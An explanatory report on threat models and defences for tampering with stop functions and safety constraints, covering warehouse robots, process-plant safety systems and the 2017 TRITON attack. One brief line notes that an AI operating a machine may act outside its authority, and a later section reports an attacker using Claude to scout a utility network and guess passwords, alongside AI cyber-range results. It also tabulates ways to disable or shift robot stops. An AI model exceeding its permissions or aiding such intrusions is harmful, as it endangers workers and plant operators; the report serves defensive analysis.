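# Tampering with safety constraints and stop mechanisms in autonomous systems: threat models and defences

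## How does an autonomous machine stop, and what counts as tampering?

An autonomous machine, such as a warehouse robot, driverless car or drone, works without a person directing each movement. Such machines need a reliable way to halt when they should, as do larger automated plants such as refineries and power stations. A *stop function* brings a machine or process to a halt, or into another safe state, when a set condition occurs or a person demands it. A *safety constraint* is a limit that the machine must not exceed, such as a speed, a pressure, a force or a boundary, together with the logic that enforces it. *Tampering* is an unauthorised change that makes a stop function or safety constraint fail, act late, act at the wrong threshold or act without cause.

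A defeated stop function often goes unnoticed because the machine still works, and people keep walking past the machine until someone needs to stop it.

### From the scanner to the contactor

A mobile robot that moves pallets around a warehouse illustrates most of the engineering. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace regulator's technical manual, describes such robots as navigating to specified locations on their own, with no place for a driver to sit or stand. Suppose the robot has a laser scanner at the front, a safety controller, motor drives, an emergency-stop button on its body and a remote stop carried by a supervisor.

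Real products follow much the same layout. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 User Guide* (2023) lists a safety PLC and several contactors, heavy-duty relays that connect and disconnect power, among the robot's parts. A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and relays. A safety PLC is one kind of *safety controller*, a controller certified for stop functions and kept separate from the one that runs the machine. ABB likewise fits its mobile robots with safety laser scanners, a safety PLC and emergency-stop buttons.

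Now a worker steps out from between two racks. The scanner sweeps a laser beam across the floor ahead and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Its settings define a protective field, an area in front of the robot that must stay empty while the robot moves. The worker's leg is inside that area, so the scanner switches off the signal that it normally sends to the safety controller. The controller also receives signals from the button and the remote stop, and it switches off its own outputs if any signal is missing. Those outputs were holding the contactors closed, so the contactors now open, the drives lose power and the brakes clamp. The whole chain consists of a sensor, some logic and a device that removes power, and a stop fails if any one of them fails.

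A fast or heavily loaded robot needs more room to stop, so ABB's scanners switch between protective fields according to the robot's speed and load. The safety constraint therefore consists of a set of fields and the measurements that select among them, and a wrong speed reading can undermine it even if the scanner works correctly.

Designers also duplicate parts of the chain. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, explains that the robot standard of the time, EN ISO 10218, required "single-fault safety", meaning that one broken component must not cancel the stop. Usually, two processors process the same signals and compare their data. Each has its own path to the shut-down device, typically a power contactor, which reports its state back to them.

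### Why safety has its own layer

The robot also contains a second computer, which plans routes, avoids obstacles and exchanges orders with the warehouse network. It also stops the robot frequently in daily operation, but engineers do not rely on it to protect people. According to DGUV, the electronic program for production tasks does not normally fulfil the safety requirements, so an independent two-channel protection system must be able to override it. If one program both drove the robot and guarded against driving errors, a single fault could cause a dangerous movement and disable the protection against it.

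Several industries apply the same principle of keeping protection separate from control. OSHA's glossary defines a limiting device as one that stops all robot motion and is independent of the control program and the application programs. The US federal design criteria for nuclear power plants (eCFR) require enough separation that the failure of any one component, whether used only for control or shared with protection, leaves a protection system that still meets every reliability requirement. LMU's industrial security lecture notes, *OT Security Notes* (2026), go furthest, with separate hardware, power supplies and networks, no shared code, and different teams for engineering and maintenance.

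A separate layer is of little use if a broken wire can disable it, so designers make the loss of power or signal stop the machine. Current flows continuously through the emergency-stop circuit, and pressing the button interrupts it. A cut cable or a loose plug does the same, so the most common faults also stop the machine. A design that needed a signal to stop the machine would fail without anyone noticing. A remote stop can use a *heartbeat*, a radio signal that must keep arriving for the robot to keep running.

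This choice causes unwanted stops, so even a sound fail-safe design can create a motive for defeating it. DGUV gives the example of the teach pendant, the hand-held unit a technician uses to program a robot arm. The pendant carries an emergency-stop button, so unplugging it stops the whole system. Plants that move pendants between robots need a circuit that temporarily bridges the gap left by the unplugged pendant. DGUV warns that the pushbutton for this bridge may stick, or that staff may lock it down for convenience, and recommends a time limit on the bridge.

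### Emergency stops, protective stops and the three categories

The worker in front of the scanner triggered a *protective stop*, in which a protective device detects a hazardous situation and halts the robot without a human command. Light curtains and door switches do the same for robot arms in fenced cells. DGUV notes that every industrial robot must have a physical input for protective stops in addition to the one for emergency stops.

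A person triggers an *emergency stop* by pressing a red button on a yellow background. The stop must override all other functions in all operating modes, according to a clause of the machinery standard EN 60204-1 that JVL reproduces in a motor manual. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, explains that the stop command must persist until someone resets it by hand where it was given, and that the reset may only permit a restart, not trigger one. The emergency stop is a backup, and ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, from a robot maker's safety manual, states that it must not substitute for safeguards. The person in danger may not press the button because they are unconscious, trapped or looking the other way.

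Both kinds of stop can bring the machine to rest in different ways. IEC 60204-1, which Europe adopted as EN 60204-1, distinguishes three stop categories:

| Category | What happens to the power | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removed from the motors immediately | Emergency and protective stops |
| 1 | Kept on to brake the machine under control, then removed at standstill | Emergency and protective stops |
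| 2 | Kept on during braking and afterwards | Protective stops, if a safety function monitors the standstill |

Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, but the mechanical brakes have to absorb all the motion, and DGUV points out that the resulting wear impairs safety. A warehouse robot may also drop its load. Category 1 is gentler because the motors do the braking, but it relies on drive electronics that are normally unsuitable for safety functions. If these fail during the stop, the machine may coast or even accelerate. A safety timer therefore removes the power after a fixed interval, whatever the electronics have done. Some newer controllers also monitor the whole deceleration.

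### The same chain in a plant

In a refinery or chemical works, the equivalent of the robot's safety layer is the *safety instrumented system* (SIS). The *SIS* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as sensors, logic solvers and final control elements that take a process to a safe state "when predetermined conditions are violated". The logic solver is the plant's safety controller, and the final element is usually a valve. If the liquid in a reactor vessel rises too high, a level sensor reports it, the safety controller compares the reading with its limit, and a valve closes the feed line. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* adds that some systems also have permissive functions, which let a process proceed only under safe conditions, and functions that limit the consequences of an accident already under way.

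Four other pieces of equipment matter for tampering. An ordinary PLC, or a network of them, runs the process from minute to minute. An *engineering workstation* is the computer from which staff write controller logic and load it. An *operator display*, often called a human-machine interface or HMI, shows measurements and alarms in the control room. A *mode switch* is a physical key or switch on a controller that permits or forbids changes to its program. (Robot arms have a lockable selector as well, but that one chooses between setting-up and automatic operation.)

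Plants keep control and safety systems apart for the same reason robot builders do. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) reports that IEC 61511, the SIS standard for the process industries, strongly recommends complete separation of sensors, computers, valves and even power supplies, and that industry has adopted the principle. However, many plants run a data link between the two systems so that operators can see the safety system's measurements on their ordinary displays.

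Engineers grade a stop function by how rarely it lets people down. The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that it does not act when needed, and the *safety integrity level* (SIL) sets how small that chance must be. For functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 uses these bands:

| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction (1 ÷ PFD) |
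|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A robot's protective stop may act many times a day, so manufacturers state its reliability as a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for one robot's emergency stop (SIL 3), or roughly one dangerous failure in 35 million hours, and 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for its protective stop (SIL 2), or roughly one in 2.6 million hours. These rates cover only component failures.

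### Where standing still is dangerous

So far "stop" has mostly meant standstill. The *safe state* is the condition in which a machine or process does the least harm, and it varies widely.

A metal press is easy to stop safely. The danger comes from its moving ram, so the press is safe once the ram is still and a brake or mechanical support holds it there. Loss of power can bring this about. Standing still is usually safe for the warehouse robot too, but not if it blocks a fire exit or keeps a person pinned against a rack.

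A car that brakes to a halt in a live motorway lane risks being hit from behind. To reach a safe state, it has to slow down, change lanes and stop on the hard shoulder, which requires working sensors, steering and brakes for perhaps half a minute after the fault. A multirotor drone cannot stop safely in the air, because cutting its motors would drop it on anyone below. Its stop function has to keep it flying long enough to land.

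A nuclear reactor must be able to shut down safely and then keep its cooling running. The US criteria require the protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state the designer has shown to be acceptable, if it loses electricity or becomes disconnected. Fission products in the fuel keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the criteria also require a system that can remove this heat using either on-site or off-site power alone, even after a single failure. Two physically independent circuits must supply power from the grid, and one of them must be available within seconds of a loss-of-coolant accident.

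These differences change what an attacker has to do to cause harm. Cutting a wire or jamming a radio link will normally halt the press or the warehouse robot and lose some production. The same interference could bring down a drone whose designer treated "motors off" as the safe response. When safety depends on a system continuing to run, an attacker can cause harm just by cutting off its power or communication.

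### Five effects of tampering

Attackers can get into a system in many ways, but a person standing next to the machine faces one or more of five effects.

The most direct form of tampering is a *disabled stop*. The scanner detects the worker, but the safety controller no longer reacts, or it reacts and the contactors stay closed. A *moved threshold* is harder to spot because the stop still works in a casual test. If someone shortens a robot's protective field from two metres to half a metre, the robot will still halt for a box placed right in front of it, but at full speed it will hit a person. In a plant, the equivalent is a pressure limit set higher than the vessel can withstand.

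A *delayed action* can be just as harmful. If its stop comes 0.4 seconds late, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels a further 60 centimetres, which may be more than the whole safety margin. In a plant, the critical delay might be minutes.

With a *blinded operator*, the stop equipment may be intact, but the display shows normal values or suppresses the alarm, so nobody presses the button. This removes the human half of the protection and hides any other change. Finally, a *false stop* halts the machine without cause. This is often harmless for a single warehouse robot, but not for the drone. If a fleet stops twenty times a shift, its operators also have a strong reason to bridge the scanners themselves.

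Whether disabling a safety device counts as tampering depends on whether it was authorised, not on the physical state of the equipment. OSHA's glossary defines *muting* as the deactivation of a presence sensor during part of a robot's cycle. A designer may plan this after a risk assessment. If a technician wires up the same deactivation to save time, it is tampering under the definition used here, even if the technician means no harm.

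### Why protection against random failure is not enough

Most of the measures above protect against a part breaking. Safety standards also address design and software mistakes through reviews and testing, but the classic methods do not assume an attacker. The table of contents in NIST's 2023 guide to industrial security lists adversarial events separately from structural, environmental and accidental ones. The distinction matters because several assumptions that hold for accidents fail under attack.

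DGUV considers it "rather unlikely" that the drive electronics will fail at the moment of an emergency stop, though it does not rule this out. That is a fair judgement for random faults, which occur independently of the stop command. But an attacker can design a fault to occur when the stop command is given.

DGUV also assumes that faults in the drive electronics will show up as malfunctions in production, since the same electronics run the machine all day. This is true of a worn component, but someone who alters only the stopping behaviour can leave production unaffected, so normal operation doesn't show that the stop function is intact.

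Tampering also makes duplication less effective. Comparing the results of two processors will reveal a defect in one of them, but not a wrong limit that an intruder has loaded into both, because both then compute the same wrong answer.

The most far-reaching assumption is that the control and safety systems fail independently. Tantawy and colleagues accept this for physical failures of well-separated systems, which allows engineers to multiply the probabilities. If one system fails in 1 case out of 10 and the other in 1 out of 100, both fail together in 1 out of 1,000. But an intruder who takes over the control system can use the data link to reach the SIS, and this route may be easier than a direct attack because the SIS treats the control system as trusted. The first failure then makes the second more likely, so the figure of 1 in 1,000 is no longer valid.

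## Who tampers with stop mechanisms, and what do they need?

Engineers can estimate how often a contactor will weld shut, but nobody can give a comparable rate for someone deciding to shorten a protective field. To plan for deliberate changes, security engineers write a *threat model*, a description of who might attack a system, how and why. In *Impact of security on safety*, Karachristou and Clark developed one for an arc-welding cell with a collaborative robot, an arm that shares its workspace with people. They sorted attackers by type, position relative to the robot, resources, goals and technical capabilities. For stop functions, the most important properties are the attacker's goal, access, knowledge of the machine and tolerance for being discovered.

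The effect an attacker needs depends on their goal. An attacker who wants to interrupt production only needs to cause a false stop. One who wants to injure a person or destroy equipment has to disable a stop, delay it or change the threshold that triggers it.

Attackers' access ranges from physical contact with the machine to a login on a distant network. Karachristou and Clark place an attacker who listens to a robot's radio traffic within 15 metres of the robot, and one who interferes with its signals within 150 metres.

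Knowledge of the machine includes knowing the product, such as how to load a program into a certain controller, and the process, such as which valve must never open while a pump is running. Process knowledge matters more in a plant than in a warehouse. People step in front of warehouse robots every day, so an attacker who has disabled a stop there only has to wait. A plant may need a particular shutdown less than once a year, so an attacker who wants damage soon must also create the dangerous condition, which requires knowing the process.

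How willing attackers are to be discovered limits the methods they can use. An intruder who wants to stay hidden for months needs a change that passes routine tests and raises no alarm, but a group that plans to boast about the attack does not.

### How the standards classify attackers and attacks

IEC 62443, the international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, grades protection by the attacker it should withstand:

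| Security level | Attacker the protection should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident |
| 2 | Someone who acts deliberately, with simple means, few resources, general skills and little motivation |
| 3 | Someone with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control and moderate motivation |
| 4 | Someone with sophisticated means, extensive resources, skills specific to industrial control and high motivation |

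These levels are easy to confuse with the four safety integrity levels (SILs), but they aren't based on failure probabilities. A safety controller can meet SIL 3 and still accept a new program from anyone who plugs in a laptop.

In these grades, skills, resources and motivation also rise together, which fits stop functions poorly. A night-shift technician with a grudge has almost no resources but knows the machine thoroughly and holds the cabinet key. The technician's skills belong to level 3 and the budget to level 2, and the scale doesn't account for having the key. Anyone who picks a site's level by imagining increasingly sophisticated hackers may overlook this person.

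MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues how adversaries attack industrial control systems in ATT&CK for ICS. The catalogue classifies attacks by purpose (tactic) and method (technique) rather than by who carries them out. The tactic *Inhibit Response Function* covers attempts to keep safety, protection and operator-intervention functions from responding to a failure or hazard, including by disabling stops, moving thresholds or suppressing alarms.

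*Loss of Safety* and *Loss of Protection* describe outcomes, and MITRE lists both under a separate tactic called Impact. *Loss of Safety* means that functions meant to keep a process safe in dangerous conditions, such as those of a SIS, no longer do so. *Loss of Protection* concerns functions that limit the effects of faults, such as the relays that disconnect an overloaded power line. Separating outcomes from attempts lets investigators record that an intruder tried to inhibit a response function without claiming that the plant lost its protection. A false stop fits neither outcome, because the stop function acted. MITRE covers the resulting losses under entries such as *Loss of Productivity and Revenue*.

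### Workers, insiders, suppliers, criminals and states

Some people who defeat stop functions mean no harm. They want to finish a job, and the guard is slowing them down. DGUV, for example, warns about staff who lock down the bridging pushbutton for a robot's teach pendant. Such staff have full physical access to the machine, know its behaviour well, and may not bother to hide a bypass that their colleagues also find convenient.

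Passwords and locks do little against someone who needs the key for legitimate work. Removing the motive helps more, for example by choosing protective fields that don't stop the robot for every passing pallet, or by providing a slow setting-up mode so that nobody has to defeat the door switch to see inside. A time limit on each bypass restores the stop if someone forgets to. Forgotten bypasses are also a security risk, since an intruder may find that staff have already disabled the stop.

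A disgruntled insider has the same access and knowledge but wants to cause damage. Karachristou and Clark call active employees the hardest attackers to account for, because they have physical access to the robot and understand it. They also rate former employees as a high threat, because they still understand the robot after they leave. An insider who wants to keep the job will try to avoid discovery and will prefer a change that looks like wear or a setting error. Karachristou and Clark's list of threats includes small, unnoticed changes to how a component runs and the deletion of logs afterwards. Requiring a second person to approve each change to the safety program, and keeping a log that the person making the change cannot edit, would address both.

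Suppliers and maintainers often have the most useful access of anyone outside the site. They carry laptops with the engineering software, know the same product from dozens of customers and may connect remotely. Five US agencies warn in NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that owners who rely on such firms may not realise that their controllers are exposed. Attackers can also exploit a supplier's access without the supplier's involvement. *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by the Russian security company Kaspersky's ICS CERT team, describes a February 2026 intrusion at a Russian manufacturer through a contractor's account on the manufacturer's remote-access system. That attack was on office computers, but the account of a contractor who services safety controllers would have given the intruders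 a more direct route to the stop functions.

Criminals mostly want money, and they can get it without touching a safety controller. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington argues that organised groups avoid physical harm because injuring people is bad for business. His judgement about incentives applies less well to false stops, which can put pressure on a company without hurting anyone. An extortionist also has to reveal the attack at some point to be paid.

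Activists and hobbyists have less defined motives and often less skill. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) includes in this group an incident in Taiwan that delayed four trains by 48 minutes, and compares it to one in which a Polish schoolboy derailed trams.

States can spend years preparing. The 2017 attack in which the TRITON malware reached a plant's safety controllers belongs in this category. According to TechTarget, the US industrial-security company Dragos reports that several groups now map control loops and copy configuration files and alarm data once they are inside a plant. Its researchers conclude that someone is telling these teams to prepare to act. Dragos sells monitoring for such networks, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but an attacker would need alarm data and control-loop maps to move a threshold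 unnoticed. A state preparing for a future conflict can tolerate very little risk of discovery before the conflict starts, but may tolerate much more afterwards.

An AI system that operates a machine may itself act outside its authority, so the threat model should include its permissions as well as the staff's.

### The warehouse robot under attack

The warehouse robot has many points where someone could interfere with a stop, and the access needed varies widely. Several of the entries below adapt threats that Karachristou and Clark identified for the welding cell, such as false sensor signals, radio jamming and deliberate triggering of the emergency stop.

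| Point in the stop chain | Access needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Hands on the robot | Moved threshold if the scanner no longer points where it should; disabled stop if a false signal replaces its output |
| Protective-field settings | The scanner's configuration software, its password and a connection | Moved threshold |
| Speed reading that selects the field | Hands on the wheel sensor, or control of the link that carries its data | Moved threshold, because the robot uses a short field at high speed |
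| Safety controller's program | An engineering workstation, or a laptop with the same software and password | Disabled stop, delayed action or moved threshold |
| Contactors and brakes | An open cabinet and tools | Disabled stop or longer stopping distance |
| Emergency-stop button | Hands on the robot | False stop if someone presses it; disabled stop if someone bridges its circuit |
| Remote stop and heartbeat | Radio equipment within range | False stop from jamming; disabled remote stop only if the attacker can imitate a valid heartbeat |
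| Fleet software and operator display | A login on the warehouse network | Blinded operator; false stops |

An outsider with a radio or a stolen warehouse login can mostly only halt robots or mislead the supervisor. To make a robot run into someone, an attacker needs either physical access to it or the configuration tools, which makes the service laptop one of the most valuable targets in the building. Employees and maintenance firms normally have this access, so an outsider who breaks into the maintenance firm is in nearly the same position as an insider.

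The existing safety design covers some rows. If someone wedges one of two contactors closed, the other still cuts the power, and the first one's feedback signal should show that it did not open. This check would miss a wire across a contactor's power contacts, because the contactor itself still opens. The field settings have no comparable check, because a scanner with a half-metre field is working as configured. Someone has to compare the settings with the approved ones, or drive the robot towards a test object at full speed.

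Hardly any of the tampering listed in the table requires rare expertise. Anyone who has worked near the robot understands that shortening its protective field is dangerous, and that knowledge applies in thousands of warehouses where the same model does the same job. Tampering at a refinery requires more knowledge of the particular site.

### Is knowledge of the process the real barrier?

Cyberattacks rarely have physical effects. Waterfall Security Solutions, an Israeli security vendor, counted 57 worldwide in 2025 that did, according to TechTarget. That count includes physical effects of every kind, not only disabled stop mechanisms, and excludes physical tampering by workers, such as bridging a door switch.

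Attempts to reach industrial equipment are far more common. Between September and November 2025, the network-security company Cato Networks counted automated read requests over a common industrial protocol to 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* cites this count and argues that the gap exists because process knowledge limits attackers more than access does. According to the article, sending a new value to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but knowing which value will wreck the plant takes experience in that industry.

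The best evidence comes from Kaspersky ICS CERT's review of attacks on Israeli refrigeration systems. Profero, an incident-response firm, investigated the attacks and attributes them to Cyber Isnaad Front, which it describes as a persona directed by the Iranian state. In one case the intruder changed a refrigeration controller's operating values, protection thresholds and alarm limits. Changing only the operating values would probably have triggered the protection or an alarm. Changing all three removed both the automatic protection and the operators' warning, and the goods would have spoiled if staff had not noticed the changes themselves.

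At a food producer, an intruder switched valves on the gas cooler and the receiver (a refrigerant storage vessel) to manual and fixed them open. Liquid carbon dioxide ran into the compressors and destroyed them, and some of the gas escaped into the atmosphere. The intruder also changed the central controller's login details, which locked the operators out. Engineers spent most of a week fitting compressors of a different type and reworking the system around them. Someone with access only to the controller could not have tampered with a cut-out that was wired directly to the compressor motors and had no settings the controller could change.

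Whoever carried out this attack understood refrigeration. Kaspersky ICS CERT contrasts it with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water-treatment and desalination plants. The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026) dates the first known sample to 29 June 2025, days after the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. The security company Darktrace found that the malware was meant to run only on computers in Israel with water-treatment software installed. However, a programming error makes the country check fail every time, so the malware deletes itself. It searches for three industrial protocols but has code that even partly works for only one.

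Kaspersky ICS CERT writes that the ZionSiphon malware, if active, could cause significant damage by raising chlorine levels and pressure. That is hard to reconcile with its own description of the chlorine function. The malware looks through a list of configuration files, appends a fixed block of text to the first one it finds, then stops. This would cause harm only if the plant's software read the text as a valid setting and no separate limit on chlorine dosing prevented the increase. The malware's developers knew that too much chlorine is dangerous, but there is little sign in the code that they knew how a real plant controls it.

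ZionSiphon is weaker support for the process-knowledge argument than Help Net Security suggests. A faulty country check disabled the malware. This was an ordinary software bug, and knowledge of water treatment would not have helped anyone find it. The malware may also be an early draft that its developers never meant to release.

The argument has a more general weakness, because incident reviews mostly cover attackers who got in. Among people who already have access, knowledge will seem to separate the dangerous from the harmless. When a password or a separate network keeps an intruder away from the controllers, there is no sabotage to report, so the reviews don't show the value of that barrier.

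How much an attacker needs to know also depends on the intended effect. Profero found that the intruder had wiped a refrigeration controller's whole configuration, including the assignment of its inputs to temperature and pressure sensors. Restoring it took several days. Wiping a configuration or changing a password takes much less understanding than choosing which valves to open. Such crude interference could be enough to cause an accident if the target were a drone in flight.

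Process knowledge is therefore a real barrier to precise, hidden damage in a custom-built plant with a separate SIS. The attacker has to understand the hazard, know which protection responds to it, and defeat that protection. This barrier is much lower for attacking mass-produced robots or causing false stops, where access matters more.

### How far AI lowers the barrier

Kaspersky ICS CERT expects AI to give attackers the process knowledge they now lack. It argues that industrial companies increasingly put their engineering problems to public AI models, and that attackers will one day exploit the knowledge that accumulates there. The evidence from 2026 so far, however, shows AI helping attackers more with access than with process knowledge.

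The strongest official warning is the joint advisory on Siemens controllers that the US National Security Agency announced on 19 August 2026 (NSA, 2026). Unnamed attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, against Siemens PLCs in the United States. They searched the internet for exposed or poorly protected controllers, exploited weak or default logins, and read and wrote data on the devices. The targeted models include safety controllers, so the stop functions may run on the device under attack.

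The agencies report no damage. They assess the activity as reconnaissance and capability development, probably in preparation for later disruption, and say only that manipulation of interlocks and emergency shutdown systems could follow. Their ATT&CK classification of the observed techniques does not include Inhibit Response Function. But the attackers had already written to controllers, which the agencies think may have been a test or a way of getting into position.

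The agencies say AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools, but they give no measurements. The scripts rely on a public software library and known weaknesses, and the advisory gives no indication that the attackers learned from AI which values a given plant depends on. The countermeasures are therefore familiar: the agencies tell owners to take controllers off the internet, install updates, set passwords and write protection, and let only authorised engineering workstations connect. A write command outside a maintenance window should raise an alert. The separate 2026 campaign against US water and energy controllers, which the agencies link to Iran, also depended on exposed devices.

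Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes one intrusion in more detail. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and used commercial AI models for much of the work. One victim was the water and drainage utility of the Monterrey area. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the operation, most of them AI-generated scripts. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to write and revise the attack tools, including a 17,000-line script, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

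In January 2026, the attacker had Claude explore the utility's office network. Within hours of gaining access, Claude singled out a server that linked that network to the industrial equipment and rated it an important target. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems before then. Claude then read the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically on the server's login page. None of them worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control network.

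Recognising an industrial gateway from its login page and manual is useful to an intruder, but it requires far less expertise than knowing which valve positions will destroy a compressor. Help Net Security therefore goes too far when it reads this episode as AI supplying the scarce expertise. Dragos itself concludes that current models add no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, and that they only sped up the work and made those systems easier to notice. In Monterrey, the access barrier held because the correct password was not on the list the intruder tried.

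Controlled tests show more technical ability than either case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack on its own over many steps. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model, announced in April 2026, failed to complete this range. It got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first success by any model.

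AISI's range tests show that a model can carry an attack through to a simulated industrial system without a human expert choosing each step. This is still far from defeating a stop function in a working plant, because AISI gives the model its first foothold in a small network, no defenders are watching, and there is no penalty for setting off an alert.

Discovery may be the larger problem for an attacker who relies on such agents. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of test networks for AI systems, the systems completed a fair share of realistic attack tasks, but they behaved inconsistently between runs, walked into decoys and left warning signals when defenders were active. An activist who wants a visible false stop could tolerate these flaws, but they would rule out agents like the ones tested for someone who needs a changed pressure limit to go unnoticed until the day it matters.

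## What happened when malware reached a plant's safety controllers in 2017?

In 2017, intruders loaded malware onto the safety controllers of a working petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Most accounts call the malware TRITON, but Dragos calls it TRISIS and US government analysts call it HatMan. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), written at MITRE for the US Defense Department, describes the attack as the first publicly reported one to target a safety instrumented system. The attack caused no physical damage, but it shut the plant down twice.

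Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which the US Department of Energy funded, names the victim as Petro Rabigh, a refining and petrochemical company on the Red Sea coast. Hart Energy notes that the later US indictment does not name the refinery, and Jeffries and colleagues treat the identification as unconfirmed.

### From the office network to the safety controllers

The intruders entered the company's office network through a poorly configured firewall by May 2017. They may have entered much earlier, because Jeffries and colleagues cite a finding by Mandiant, a security company that investigated the attack, that the group was on that network for at least a year before it reached the SIS. The intruders stole administrators' passwords and moved on to a historian, a server that stores measurements from the plant. Around 29 May, according to Idaho National Laboratory, they used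 the historian and a stolen login to take remote control of an engineering workstation.

This workstation belonged to the distributed control system, the network of controllers that runs the refinery from minute to minute, but it was also connected to the safety controllers. The intruders could now reach both sets of controllers from one computer. Such links bring safety data to the operator displays and, as Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) points out, save wiring and support costs.

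The safety controllers were Triconex Tricon models made by Schneider Electric. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that, according to US prosecutors, the intruders then gathered log files about the Triconex equipment, tried to disable security controls, installed a backdoor on the workstation and studied how the workstation communicated with the controllers. They found that some controllers would accept new code only after someone turned a physical key to the program position, and that on others the key was already in that position.

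Engineers need the program position only while they are changing the safety program, but staff at this refinery had left the key there during normal operation. A remote intruder could not have turned the key to that position.

### What the malware changed

*MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes malware with two parts. One part ran on a computer in the safety network, disguised as the vendor's own software for reading controller logs. It loaded the other part onto the controller much as an engineer would load a new program. The loaded code then exploited a previously unknown flaw to alter the controller's firmware, the built-in software that runs it, in working memory.

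From then on, an attacker on the safety network could read and change the controller's memory and run further code while the controller was protecting the plant. Leaving the mode switch in the run position would have kept the malware out, but turning it back to run after the infection would not have disabled the malware. A full reset would have. The change existed only in working memory, so resetting a suspect controller also destroys evidence.

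TRITON gave the intruders the means to disable a stop or change a threshold on one type of processor module running firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4, but it did neither by itself. Making a harmful change to the refinery's shutdown logic would have been a further step that required knowing what each controller protected.

### Two shutdowns and a wrong diagnosis

On 2 June, an early version of the malware tripped a safety controller, and the refinery stopped. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Schneider Electric's engineers blamed a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week. The intruders kept their access for another two months and tested their software several times.

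They then installed an updated version on another controller whose key was in the program position, and within hours it was on several more. Dragos found that each run of the malware could attack only one controller, which makes Dark Reading's claim that it copied itself doubtful. More likely, a person or an additional script ran it repeatedly.

The emergency shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, an extract from an E&E News article, reports that engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. The extract mentions two shutdown systems, whereas Idaho National Laboratory counts six controllers.

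The outage lasted until 14 August. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, or less than $100,000 a day. This looks low for the complete shutdown the laboratory describes. According to the E&E News extract, only part of the complex went offline, which may partly explain the low figure.

This time the company called in a team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5 per cent of it. E&E News reports that the plant was in a "state of panic" and that nobody could rule out a malicious insider. The responders found the TRITON files, along with a good deal of other malware of unknown origin. CyberScoop's *Trisis has the security world spooked, stumped and searching for answers* reports that Schneider Electric's technicians at first mistook the TRITON files for everyday plant software. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the attack was not fully understood until November,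 about three months after the second shutdown.

After the discovery, the attackers broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

### Why the controllers stopped the plant

A Tricon controller has three processor modules that run the same logic. According to Dragos, the modules vote on the outputs each cycle, and the controller takes a module out of service if it doesn't match the other two. In August, the application code failed a validation check between the redundant processors, and the controllers put the plant into its safe state. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware.

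The shutdown is good evidence for fail-safe design. The controllers were designed to stop on an unexplained internal fault, so the shutdown worked even though they could not detect an intruder. If the designers had put continued production first, the refinery might have kept running with attackers in control of its safety controllers.

The incident is weak evidence that the same checks would catch a more careful attacker. Programming mistakes caused both emergency shutdowns, and a better-tested version of the malware might not contain them. Comparing the controller's three processors would not reveal a well-made alteration copied to all three, because they would still agree. The malware also altered one of the controller's checks on its own memory, which suggests that the malware's developers knew such checks could expose them.

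ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*, the first edition of the CISA analysis, warned that the malware's developers might have fixed its bugs and that a working copy might exist. CISA later described a test in which analysts fixed the known bugs and confirmed that the malware could run code of an attacker's choosing on a Tricon.

### What were the intruders trying to do?

The simplest explanation is that the attackers wanted a costly false shutdown. Dragos argued in December 2017 that this was the most likely purpose of any attack on a SIS, because it takes far less knowledge of the process than causing physical damage. When a safety system trips for no visible reason, operators also begin to doubt it, and production may stay down while they look for the cause. The refinery lost more than two weeks of operation in this way.

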